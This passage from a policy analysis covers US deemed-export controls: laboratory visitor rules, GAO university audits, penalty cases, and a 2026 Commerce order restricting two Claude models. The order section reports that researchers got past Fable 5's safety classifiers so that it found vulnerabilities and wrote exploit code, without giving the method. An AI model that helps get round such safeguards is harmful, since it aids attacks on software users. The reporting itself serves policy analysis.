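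Richmond told the Senate hearing that a ban should not cover research that scientists will publish anyway. Richmond added that 88% of graduates with Chinese citizenship were still in the United States five years later, and 81% after ten years. Anna Puglisi, a former US counterintelligence officer, warned there that China benefits both when the United States ignores the problem and when it closes its doors. But Puglisi also said that collaboration should be reciprocal. Cotton had pointed out that Russia and China do not let American scientists into their equivalent laboratories.

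The senators' best argument is that visitors can conceal ties, because an indices check can't find a tie that no agency knows about. Their argument about compulsion is weaker for the many scientists who settle in the United States, though these scientists may have relatives in China whom the Chinese government could threaten. Their argument about limited review capacity supports hiring more reviewers at least as well as it supports a ban.

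A ban with waivers would still let the department admit someone it wanted, as Dabbar told the hearing, but it would probably exclude most of the people who now come. A laboratory is unlikely to seek federal clearance and a notice to Congress for a three-day visit, and about 1,900 of the approvals for Chinese nationals in 2025 were for short visits. Limiting the ban to research restricted in the risk matrix would exclude fewer people and still protect the work that the senators worry about most.

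### What inspectors have found

Older audits suggest that laboratories can neglect both the checks on foreign visitors and the end dates of their access. Between 2005 and 2009, DOE's inspector general, Gregory Friedman, reported that some laboratories had not verified visitors' passports and visas or made sure that counterintelligence reviews were done before visitors got access to sensitive systems. Some had also failed to cancel badges after visitors finished their research, which led to a serious breach at one site, as Lobsenz reported in Defense Daily.

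More recent reviews have focused on staff. In 2023 GAO found that the department had not fully implemented its insider threat program, according to ClearanceJobs' *National laboratories the weakest link in government secrecy* (2023). The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy Did Not Consistently Comply With Department Order 486.1A* (2025) concerns the rule that bars DOE and laboratory employees from foreign governments' talent recruitment programs and limits their other work for countries of risk.

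Foreign-visitor rules can't address all of this risk. Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a former Los Alamos scientist, received a five-year prison sentence in 2015 for trying to sell nuclear secrets to Venezuela. Mascheroni was a US citizen, so Order 142.3 would not have applied to him.

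## How well the system works: audits, disclosures and penalties

Audits, penalty cases and universities' own reports of violations give some idea of how well the deemed export rule works. Most of this evidence concerns compliance procedures and parcels sent abroad. Much less of it covers how often a foreign person learns something that required a license.

### GAO's visits to nine universities

The broadest audit is GAO's *State and Commerce Should Improve Guidance and Outreach* (2020). GAO visited nine universities chosen from 292 that spent more than $15 million a year on research. It promised not to name them so that officials would speak freely. Nine universities can't represent all 292, but GAO chose large and small ones from different regions.

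GAO combined the State and Commerce Departments' guidelines into eight elements of a good compliance program and compared each university's policies with them.

| Element | What GAO found at the nine universities |
|---|---|
| Management commitment | All met it at least partly, and seven had issued public statements of support |
| Risk assessment | Four did none |
| Authorizing exports and tracking controlled items | Eight fully met it |
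| Recordkeeping | All fully met it |
| Training | Two offered no formal training |
| Internal audits | Four had done partial audits or none |
| Reporting violations | All had clear procedures |
| Compliance manual | Four had none |

The seven universities that spent the most on research generally followed the guidelines, and the two that spent the least had more gaps. Money is a likely reason, since a small university needs much the same manual and training course as a large one but has fewer projects to spread the cost over.

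The audit's main weakness is that GAO relied on what officials told it and did not check whether people followed the policies. The El Paso auditors did test control plans against the facts, and they found an incomplete staff list in every plan. A university with the same problem could have done well in GAO's comparison, because it would still have had a procedure to describe.

GAO directed much of its criticism at the government. University officials said that State and Commerce wrote their guidance with companies in mind and explained too little about fundamental research. Officials at five of the nine universities said that threat briefings from agencies such as the FBI were less useful than they could be. According to one university association, the FBI asked universities in 2015 to report researchers who had published in an international journal and graduate students who worked in laboratories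 late at night, although both behaviors are common in academic science.

GAO made four recommendations, and its tracking page lists three as implemented. The State Department met two of them in December 2022 by publishing new compliance guidelines, with examples for universities and a section on risk assessment. BIS met the third by surveying university export officers and producing a brochure for them in September 2021. The fourth, which asked the Defense Department to make sure that its officials agree on what counts as fundamental research, is still open. The department finished new guidance in August 2025, but by March 2026 it had not taken steps to send it to the officials who need it.

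### The 2022 follow-up

Two years later, in *Enforcement Agencies Should Better Leverage Information* (2022), GAO examined how the government decides which universities need attention. The Commerce Department had not identified any risk factors to guide its outreach. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had ranked about 150 universities using a single factor but had not shared the ranking with all its field offices. The FBI also relied on one factor.

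GAO reports that all eight of its recommendations are now implemented. In June 2022 Commerce started an Academic Outreach Initiative, chose 20 priority universities and assigned an agent to each. This probably improved the targeting of visits, but GAO did not measure whether violations fell.

The public version of the audit also omits the difficulties of enforcing the deemed export rule at universities. GAO had studied them, but removed the topic because several departments considered parts of the material sensitive. Officials told GAO that foreign adversaries mainly target university research that is not under export control; even perfect compliance with the rule would therefore not stop them.

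### The Roth case

The best-known university case involves John Reece Roth, an electrical engineering professor at the University of Tennessee. Roth worked on an Air Force project to control the flight of small military drones with plasma actuators, which use electrically charged gas to change the airflow over a wing. A Knoxville company that he partly owned held the contract. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Roth* (2011), Roth signed a subcontract that acknowledged the second phase was subject to export controls and barred foreign nationals from the work.

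Roth nevertheless proposed two graduate students for the project, an American and a Chinese citizen named Xin Dai. After the company objected to Dai, they divided the work so that the American would handle the controlled data at the company and Dai would work at the university without it. This small control plan failed. Roth did not think Dai needed to be kept away from the data, and Dai eventually got the project's weekly reports. Dai also worked with a test stand built for the project, and an Iranian student had access to it several times.

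The university's export control officer, Robin Witherspoon, found out about Dai's work only because Roth wanted to add the Iranian student. According to the Justice Department's pretrial filing, Witherspoon learned at a meeting on May 5, 2006 that Dai had worked on the project for a year without a license. Witherspoon concluded that the data was controlled and warned Roth not to take any to China. Roth left for China on May 16 with a paper report and with controlled files on a flash drive and a laptop. While there, Roth had Dai send a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email address.

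In September 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and fifteen counts of illegal export. The judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. On appeal, Roth argued that prosecutors had to prove he knew the items were on the Munitions List. The Sixth Circuit held that it was enough to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful. *University professor is Arms Control Act violator*, Kidwell's history for the Air Force's investigators, calls Roth's conviction the first for a deemed export.

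Roth's case is a poor guide to ordinary violations because he had signed the acknowledgment, and both the company and the export officer had warned him. A professor who shared the same data without realizing it was controlled would not have committed the crime, which requires willfulness.

### A password at Intevac

BIS penalized Intevac, a California company that makes equipment for producing hard disks, because between January and May 2007 it let a Russian employee in Santa Clara use a server that held controlled drawings and blueprints for parts. BIS's *Order Relating to Intevac, Inc.* (2014) treats the release as happening when the company gave the employee a login and password that allowed the employee to view and print the files.

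Intevac applied for a deemed export license on June 5, 2007 and received it 107 days later. BIS alleged three further violations because the employee still had access during the wait. It also alleged that in 2010 an employee of Intevac's Chinese subsidiary had used a company password to open a controlled file on the California server. Intevac, which had itself disclosed the matter, paid $115,000 without admitting or denying the allegations.

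Orrick's *U.S. Government Penalizes Company for Alleged "Deemed Export" and Other Technology Export Violations* (2014) called BIS's approach aggressive because it treated giving someone access to stored data as an export. Under the wording it adopted in 2016, BIS would probably have to show that the company knew a release would follow. That would not have been difficult for the months after June 5, because by then Intevac had told BIS that the employee needed a license.

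BIS eventually licensed the same employee to see the same technology, so the penalty was for failing to get a license first. The early access probably did little harm.

### University penalties for shipments

The University of Massachusetts Lowell, Princeton and Indiana University all settled with BIS over things they had sent abroad.

In 2007 a research center at UMass Lowell sent a $191,870 atmospheric testing device, and antennae and cables worth $12,480, to Pakistan's space agency. The equipment was only EAR99, but the agency had been on the Entity List since 1998, so both shipments needed a license. This was a failure of restricted-party screening. BIS's *Order Relating to University of Massachusetts at Lowell* (2013) imposed a $100,000 penalty but suspended all of it, to be waived after two years without another violation.

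Princeton sent animal pathogens to research institutions overseas 37 times between 2013 and 2018 without the required licenses. The shipments were worth about $27,000 in total. Princeton reported them, paid $54,000 and agreed to one internal and one external audit, according to BIS's *Princeton University Resolves Allegations of Export Law Violations with Administrative Settlement* (2021).

Indiana University runs a center that supplies fruit flies to laboratories. Some of the flies carried a gene for one part of the toxin ricin, so they were subject to export controls, although they were not dangerous to the public. The university committed 42 violations by sending these flies to 16 countries without licenses. JD Supra's *BIS Announces Settlement Agreement* puts the shipments' total value below $600. The statutory maximum penalty for the 42 violations exceeded $15 million, but BIS (2024)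 announced a settlement with no fine. The university had to train its administrators and give two talks about its mistakes, and it received a one-year suspended order denying some export privileges.

| Case | Access or shipment | Self-disclosed? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth, convicted 2008 | Both: students' access, and data taken to China | No | 48 months in prison |
| UMass Lowell, 2013 | Shipment | Not stated in the order | $100,000, fully suspended |
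| Intevac, 2014 | Access, including from China | Yes | $115,000 |
| Princeton, 2021 | Shipment | Yes | $54,000 and two audits |
| Indiana, 2024 | Shipment | Yes | No fine, training and a suspended order |

### Voluntary self-disclosure

An organization that discovers its own violation can report it to BIS's Office of Export Enforcement in a voluntary self-disclosure, which BIS treats as a reason to reduce the penalty. BIS significantly reduced Indiana's penalty because of the university's disclosure, cooperation and remedial measures.

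BIS made disclosure more attractive between 2022 and 2024. Since June 2022 it has handled minor violations on a faster track, which covers good-faith misreadings of the rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Announces Further Updates to OEE's Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process for Minor Violations* (2024). BIS also gives exporters credit for reporting someone else's violation, and they can use it in a later, unrelated case of their own, according to Crowell & Moring's *New U.S. Department of Commerce Policy Further Incentivizes Disclosures* (2023).

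Disclosure doesn't guarantee leniency. Exyte disclosed unlicensed transfers to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and still had to pay $1.5 million, according to JD Supra's *BIS Imposes $1.5 Million Penalty on Exyte*. BIS can also be lenient without a disclosure. It suspended UMass Lowell's whole fine, and its order does not mention one.

BIS's *Trends in Voluntary Self-Disclosures Related to Academia* (2024) summarizes ten years of reports from universities. At least twelve concerned exports of chemicals, microorganisms or toxins, and at least nine concerned exports to organizations on the Entity List. Another eleven concerned export filings, records or misuse of the exception for temporary exports. At least nine concerned deemed exports, in which universities released controlled technology to foreign employees or students, and four of those involved Iranian nationals.

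BIS blamed the deemed exports mostly on misunderstanding of the rule, and partly on weak internal controls and training. It did not say whether any of the nine led to a penalty.

### Why so few cases concern access

A shipment leaves an invoice, a courier's record and often a customs filing. An auditor can compare these with the control list years later, so a university can arrive at a figure as exact as 37 shipments. Conversations and whiteboard sketches, like the one in the furnace laboratory, leave no such records.

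In both access cases above, someone was seeking a license around the time the violation came to light or ended. This may be a coincidence, but a specialist handling an application has to ask what the person has already seen, and a professor who never applies avoids that question.

The incentive to disclose is also weaker for access. A university that finds an unlicensed shipment knows that the government could find the same paperwork. Anyone else is unlikely to discover an unlicensed conversation, so disclosing it reduces a penalty the university would probably never face. Some universities disclose anyway, perhaps because they depend on federal funding and would suffer badly from a cover-up. The nine reports show that this happens, but not how often universities fail to disclose.

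### What a short list of penalties can mean

Few penalties could mean either that universities follow the rule well or that they break it often and almost nobody notices.

Nine disclosures in ten years is roughly one a year for the whole country. That could mean about one unlicensed release a year if universities discover and report every one, or about 90 a year if they report one in a hundred. There is no way to tell from the enforcement record which is right.

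Universities filed 76 license applications for deemed exports in fiscal years 2016 to 2020, about 15 a year, when the country had over 2 million foreign students and scholars. Most university research is not controlled, and a control plan can replace a license, which could explain much of the low number. But the number could also be low partly because universities made some releases without a license they should have had.

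In an earlier review, GAO visited 13 universities in 2006 and did not identify any violations, as the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Warns of Possible University Export Control Violations* (2006) pointed out. But GAO was reviewing policies and agency oversight, which is not a good way to find violations that happen in conversation. US counterintelligence officials reported the same year that a significant amount of protected technology left the country after companies and universities released it to foreign nationals. A federal assessment that GAO cited called the cost of foreign access "significant but unquantifiable".

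Given the state of El Paso's staff lists, the true number of unlicensed releases is probably well above nine a decade. The damage they do is less clear, since the government would have approved at least some of them, such as Intevac's.

A better estimate would require random checks. An agency could pick 100 controlled projects, compare the door and computer logs with the list of authorized people, and interview the students in confidence. If it found no unlicensed releases, it could be fairly confident that they occurred in fewer than about 3% of projects. The interviews would miss some conversations but catch more than waiting for disclosures does. To get honest answers, the agency would probably have to promise not to penalize any violations it found.

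### What compliance costs

Staff are the most visible cost of compliance. BIS reports that universities responded to their violations by setting up new offices, hiring compliance staff, buying screening software and making training mandatory. At a small university, one person may do all of this alongside other work.

Export controls also harm research. Waiting for licenses delays hiring, and officials at four of the nine universities GAO visited in 2020 said Defense Department officials interpreted the rules inconsistently. Some contracts contained export control clauses that the universities considered irrelevant, and negotiating over them slowed the work. University associations said the department increasingly restricted publication of research that the universities considered fundamental. Universities that accept only fundamental research may decline such awards. The department itself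 told Congress in 2019 that careless use of controls could reduce the flow of early ideas from universities.

From 2022 to 2024, BIS sent agents to universities and favored training over fines for minor violations. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that penalties are now rising while government training and outreach have slowed, and that Congress is considering higher fines. Powers (2026) also wrote in November, in *Mind the Gap*, that Commerce was engaging less with industry, and proposed steps to keep the burden on exporters manageable.

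The large recent penalties were for goods. In February 2026 the chipmaking equipment company Applied Materials agreed to pay $252.5 million over equipment that it and its Korean subsidiary had sent on to a restricted Chinese company, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials* (2026). BIS said the company had tried to get around a 2020 letter telling it about the license requirement. A smaller case is closer to a university's situation. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026) describes a $1.7 million penalty against Coastal for selling about $400,000 worth of brushes, classified EAR99, to two Chinese companies on the Entity List. BIS alleged that Coastal had no formal compliance procedures or did not know that it needed a license.

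Higher fines make sense for companies that evade the rules, but they are less useful against a professor who doesn't know that a manual is controlled. BIS's analysis suggests that most university violations come from a similar lack of awareness, so cutting back on training will probably do more harm on campuses than higher fines do good.

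## The June 2026 order on two Claude models, and whether using a model is an export

Until June 2026, BIS had applied the deemed export rule to what foreign people could learn from drawings, manuals, equipment and colleagues. That month, the Commerce Department issued an order applying it to people who typed questions into an AI model. The department withdrew the order after 18 days, before a court had ruled on it, so it is still unclear whether a company that hosts a model exports it when a foreign person sends a prompt and reads the answer.

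### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave access only to a small number of organizations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. Customers used both models remotely and never received the weights.

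Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of the researchers' report.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, Anthropic needed an export license before any foreign person could use either model, whether that person was in Beijing, in Toronto or on Anthropic's own staff. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists three acts that needed a license: sending the model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and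 releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violating it.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, called the order a misunderstanding and said the company would comply. Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

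On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic reopen Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and government agencies listed in an annex, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Their foreign employees no longer needed a license, and neither did Anthropic's. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, so for four days the government allowed the version with fewer safeguards and blocked the one with more. This makes sense if Lutnick was judging the users as well as the model, because Commerce can hold a listed organization responsible for its employees but knows nothing about a member of the public with a subscription. The arrangement is less like the deemed export rule than like section 126.18 of the ITAR, which lets approved foreign companies share defense articles with employees of other nationalities.

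On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to help write standards for later models, and to tell the government about malicious use (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it blocked harmless coding requests more often too. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, and computing power for joint research.

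These promises are not part of a license, unlike the conditions BIS would attach to the postdoc's license for the furnace manual. BIS withdrew the requirement without ever issuing a license, so if Anthropic broke a promise, BIS would have no license to revoke and the obvious response would be another letter.

### The government's concern and Anthropic's reply

The official reason for the order, given in Lutnick's letter, was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave a more specific account, described in law professor Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a bypass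 that made a cyber weapon workable, and that Anthropic refused when officials then asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Semafor reported an earlier worry that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. In its own tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic added that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behavior. It argued that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases.

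Anthropic's tests are the most detailed public evidence, although the company was testing its own product and wanted it back on sale. If the results are right, the order mostly kept foreign users from getting help they could have gotten from several other models. The government's case would be stronger if the bypass had given access to abilities that only Mythos had, but according to Anthropic the letter contained no technical details.

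A license requirement based on nationality was also a poor remedy for the bypass. Anyone who knew the technique could use it, including an American criminal, to whom the requirement would not have applied. The requirement was better suited to the worry about partners linked to China.

Some people suspected that the June order was politically motivated. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. These facts don't prove retaliation, but a published standard that applied to every developer would have made the suspicion easier to dismiss.

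S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, answered questions about the order at a House hearing in July. Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said that another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assesses models. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the company's safeguards from before and after the order and considered both extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an urgent shutdown, though Anthropic is the only source for it.

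### How an is-informed letter works

Most export controls are public rules that apply to every exporter, but an is-informed letter tells one company that a named transaction now needs a license, even if the item is not on the control list. The requirement starts when the company receives the letter, which BIS does not publish. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before announcing a broader rule. An earlier example is the 2020 letter to Applied Materials, which BIS accused the company of trying to get around.

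Such a letter normally concerns a few products and a few buyers, but Lutnick's, which covered two products, applied to every foreign person in the world. The public learned its exact wording only because Bloomberg obtained a copy.

The main advantage of a letter is speed, because BIS does not have to propose a rule and wait for comments. BIS also does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, and Kessler confirmed that this order had no interagency review. Commerce imposed the requirement on everyone without formally consulting those departments, even though BIS could have referred an application to them if Anthropic had sought a license for a single Canadian engineer.

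Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters. A June 2 executive order had set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler defended the use of letters, saying companies now knew that BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow that process. The withdrawn order on the Claude models may therefore still influence companies that never received a letter.

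### The two legal authorities

Commerce cited 15 CFR 744.22, which concerns military intelligence. Under paragraph (b), BIS can require a license for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that a military intelligence service in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, will end up using it. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that Mythos's reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about such services, but finds no precedent for using the provision against every foreign person regardless of country.

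Commerce could argue that a user in Canada might pass the model's answers to Russian intelligence. But an American could do so just as easily, so under that reasoning the list of countries would no longer limit anything.

The other authority, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act and allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security, whether or not a military intelligence user is involved. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this authority before. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they believe the same section requires. Kessler's testimony suggests that it had not, at least for the interagency part.

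Commerce seems to have combined the two provisions because the military intelligence rule allows an immediate letter but covers only some countries, while the emerging technology power is broader but requires Commerce to follow a procedure. Even together, they only let Commerce require licenses for exports, reexports and transfers, so Commerce would still have to show that using a hosted model is one of these.

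### The case that using a model is not an export

Suppose two Canadian citizens use Fable 5, one in Toronto and the other on a student visa in Ohio. The order covers the user in Toronto only if Anthropic sent the model out of the United States, and it covers the student only if Anthropic released technology or source code to the student. In both cases the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and the user gets only an answer.

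Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out much of the argument against Commerce. A release has to reveal technology or source code, and a Fable 5 user does not see the model's source code, weights or design. By contrast, the Intevac employee's login opened a folder of controlled drawings, so the employee could read the technology itself.

BIS's exclusion of object code from deemed exports supports the same conclusion. The exclusion applies even though a skilled engineer could reverse-engineer a compiled program into something like its source code. A Fable user has less to work with because they cannot copy or examine the model. If giving someone a whole program is not a deemed export, it is hard to see why letting them use a model remotely would be.

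When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal anything. Seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release either. Commerce would therefore have to point to something Fable 5 had revealed, not just to what a determined user might extract from it.

The object code exclusion does not cover the case of the user in Toronto, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. The better argument for that user is based on how BIS treats cloud computing, in which a customer uses software on someone else's servers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR, as long as the provider does not transfer technology or source code. The industry had relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on BIS's website when Mayer Brown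 wrote about the order.

Congress has seemed to share this view. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't have that power yet. The bill is modest evidence, since only one chamber had passed it and legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has.

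In November 2026, BIS issued a public rule to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips remotely through data centers in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS now requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The license requirement applies to the chips, which someone has to ship or transfer, so BIS did not need to call remote use an export. This doesn't prove that BIS had changed its mind since June, because an agency may choose the safer legal route without giving up the other one.

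The EAR do not cover published software, and Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could also use this as a defense because Fable 5 was so widely available. But Anthropic had let many people use the model without giving them copies. If that counted as publication, it would be harder to argue that using a model releases nothing.

### The case that it is an export

Commerce's best argument is probably distillation, in which someone sends a model a great many questions and uses the answers to train another model. The new model has its own weights but gains some of the original's ability. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models. A laboratory that rebuilds part of Fable 5's ability this way arguably gets something the export rules are meant to protect, even though it never sees the weights.

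The argument is stronger against some customers than against all of them. A person who asks Fable 5 to edit a letter is not distilling it. Object code raises the same worry because it can be reverse engineered, and BIS still leaves it out of the deemed export definition. But BIS treats someone who hands over a password as responsible if they know that an unauthorized release will follow. By analogy, a provider that kept an account open while knowing that its owner was training a copy of the model would be in a much weaker position. Under this approach, the provider would need to look for suspicious use, such as millions of systematic queries, and nationality would matter only after it had found some. Even then, Commerce would have to show that copying a model's behavior reveals technology.

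Commerce could also rely on its power over emerging technology. Congress gave it that power because the control list always lags behind new inventions, and waiting for the usual process might mean acting too late. That is a good reason to let Commerce control a new model quickly, but it doesn't explain why using the model is an export. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce did not identify which controlled product the models were needed to develop, produce or use, although the EAR's definition of technology depends on that. That definition does include the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, well before anyone could have meant a system like Claude.

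Reddie (2026), who studies risk and security at Berkeley, makes a more general policy argument in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writing that what crosses the border is "access to capability rather than possession of technology". The most serious risks from such a model come from how people use it. A foreign intelligence service that can use a hosted model to break into power stations doesn't need the weights. This is a strong reason for Congress to regulate access, but a weak reason to read the existing definition of release as if Congress had already done so.

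Overall, the present rules favor Anthropic's users, but Commerce has not conceded the point. When Lutnick announced the withdrawal, in wording reprinted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks the models "now presented". He still described access as an export or a deemed export, and said only that it no longer needed a license.

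### Controlling particular answers

Rozenshtein describes a narrower theory, in which the provider releases a particular answer rather than the model. An answer that explains how to make a controlled item may itself be controlled technology, and the provider has clearly released it because the user can read it on the screen.

Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's order does not fit this theory, because it named the two models rather than any kind of answer and did not say which controlled items the answers might help someone build. An answer that nobody has asked for yet is also only potential access. The theory could justify requiring a license for certain answers, but to justify blocking the whole model, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate those answers from the rest. The disagreement over how serious Amazon's bypass was would then matter legally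 as well as politically.

What the provider has to check depends on which theory is right.

| What Commerce controls | When an export happens | What the provider has to check |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | A foreign person gets a copy or learns what is in the file | Who can reach the file, mostly staff |
| Use of the model | A foreign person gets any answer at all | The nationality of every user |
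| Particular answers | An answer contains controlled technology | The content of every answer, then the nationality of the few users who would receive a controlled one |

The postdoc from the furnace laboratory shows how hard the last kind of check would be. Suppose the postdoc, who may not see the company's drawings of its heating elements, asks a hosted model about vacuum furnaces. General advice from textbooks is published information, which falls outside the EAR. But if the model works out a detailed method for making a controlled heating element, the answer could be production technology even though the model never had access to the drawings. Releasing that answer to the Chinese postdoc would then require a license, while releasing it to the laboratory's German member would not.

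The university classified the drawings by asking the company that made them, but nobody has classified an answer that a model has just written. The provider also can't easily tell whether the method is already in a published paper. A user could also collect the information in pieces. The postdoc might ask about installation in one conversation and overhaul in another, and eventually have all six elements of "use" technology without any single answer looking controlled.

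A simpler option is to refuse certain answers to everyone. A provider that never gives out a method for making controlled heating elements does not need to know who is asking. Anthropic's classifiers already work this way, although they screen for danger rather than for entries on the control list. But Americans, who are free to receive the technology under the deemed export rule, would lose the answers too. Many people with harmless questions would also be refused, because a classifier strict enough to catch nearly everything also stops requests that only look similar.

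In rough outline, Commerce first restricted people by nationality in June, then withdrew the restriction after Anthropic had, among other things, tightened a filter that applies to every user.

### Other powers the government could use

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control under ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items that the control list does not yet cover. BIS would first have to identify the technical thresholds that make a model a concern. Every developer could then check whether its model was above them, which other developers can't do when BIS sends a private letter to one company. But the entry would not settle whether using a listed model is an export.

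The Treasury Department, which runs economic sanctions, can restrict services more easily. Its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services, because the law behind them applies to transactions as well as exports. But that law protects "informational materials" from control, and a court might well decide that a model's answers qualify. A statute on access to AI models would be the clearest legal basis for restrictions, and Rozenshtein argues that Congress should write one if the government wants to be able to switch such models off.

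### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a US company that sells software for drafting and managing legal cases, sued the government on June 23 in federal court in Washington. The company had a contract to use Fable 5 and was building the model into its product. Its developers in Canada lost access when the order took effect, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement.

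Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, that no classification on the control list covers access to a cloud-hosted model, and that the model and its answers were protected informational materials. The classification argument was probably not its strongest, since BIS can use an is-informed letter for items that are not on the list. The location of its developers helped its case more. The military intelligence rule does not cover Canada, so the government would have had to explain why Canadian programmers working on legal software posed an unacceptable risk.

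The court never decided these questions. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane. A judge would probably have dismissed the case anyway, since there was no longer an order to vacate. Diana Shutzer, one of the lawyers, said that without clear rules every company building on American AI faces the same threat. The next company that receives or is harmed by such a letter will have to bring a new case, and if Commerce quickly withdraws that letter too, the question could stay open for years.

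### The control on model weights

When Commerce sent the June letter, it already had a control designed for AI models, ECCN 4E091, which it was not enforcing. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision published a month before the June order, explains that the AI Diffusion Rule, which created 4E091, was still legally in effect. Commerce had told its staff not to enforce the rule but had not formally repealed it. Many people, including Rozenshtein, thought the rule was gone because Commerce had announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding it.

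Enforcing 4E091 would not have achieved what Lutnick wanted. It controlled model weights, which ordinary users never receive, so enforcing it would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees with access to them. Doing so would also have been politically awkward, because the administration had called the rule harmful to American innovation.

Commerce removed 4E091 in November 2026. Unpublished weights are probably still technology subject to the EAR, but they would presumably be EAR99, which a company can send to most countries without a license. For 18 days in June, a Canadian needed a license to ask Fable 5 a question, yet since November no entry on the control list has specifically restricted sending a closed model's weights to Canada. BIS could still stop a particular transfer with another is-informed letter.

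## Controlling access inside AI companies

Customers who used Fable 5 saw only its answers, but employees of the company that trains such a model have much more access. A researcher may open the weights file, read the training software, or hear a colleague explain an unpublished method. This access is much closer to that of the postdoc reading the furnace manual than to that of a subscriber.

An AI company also resembles a university laboratory. It hired its staff, so it knows who they are and what they work on. It runs the buildings and computer accounts, and it can withdraw access or end someone's employment. Only a few of its assets are extremely sensitive. However, the fundamental research exclusion covers only work that researchers intend to publish, and AI companies keep many of their best methods secret, so they can rely on the exclusion less than universities can.

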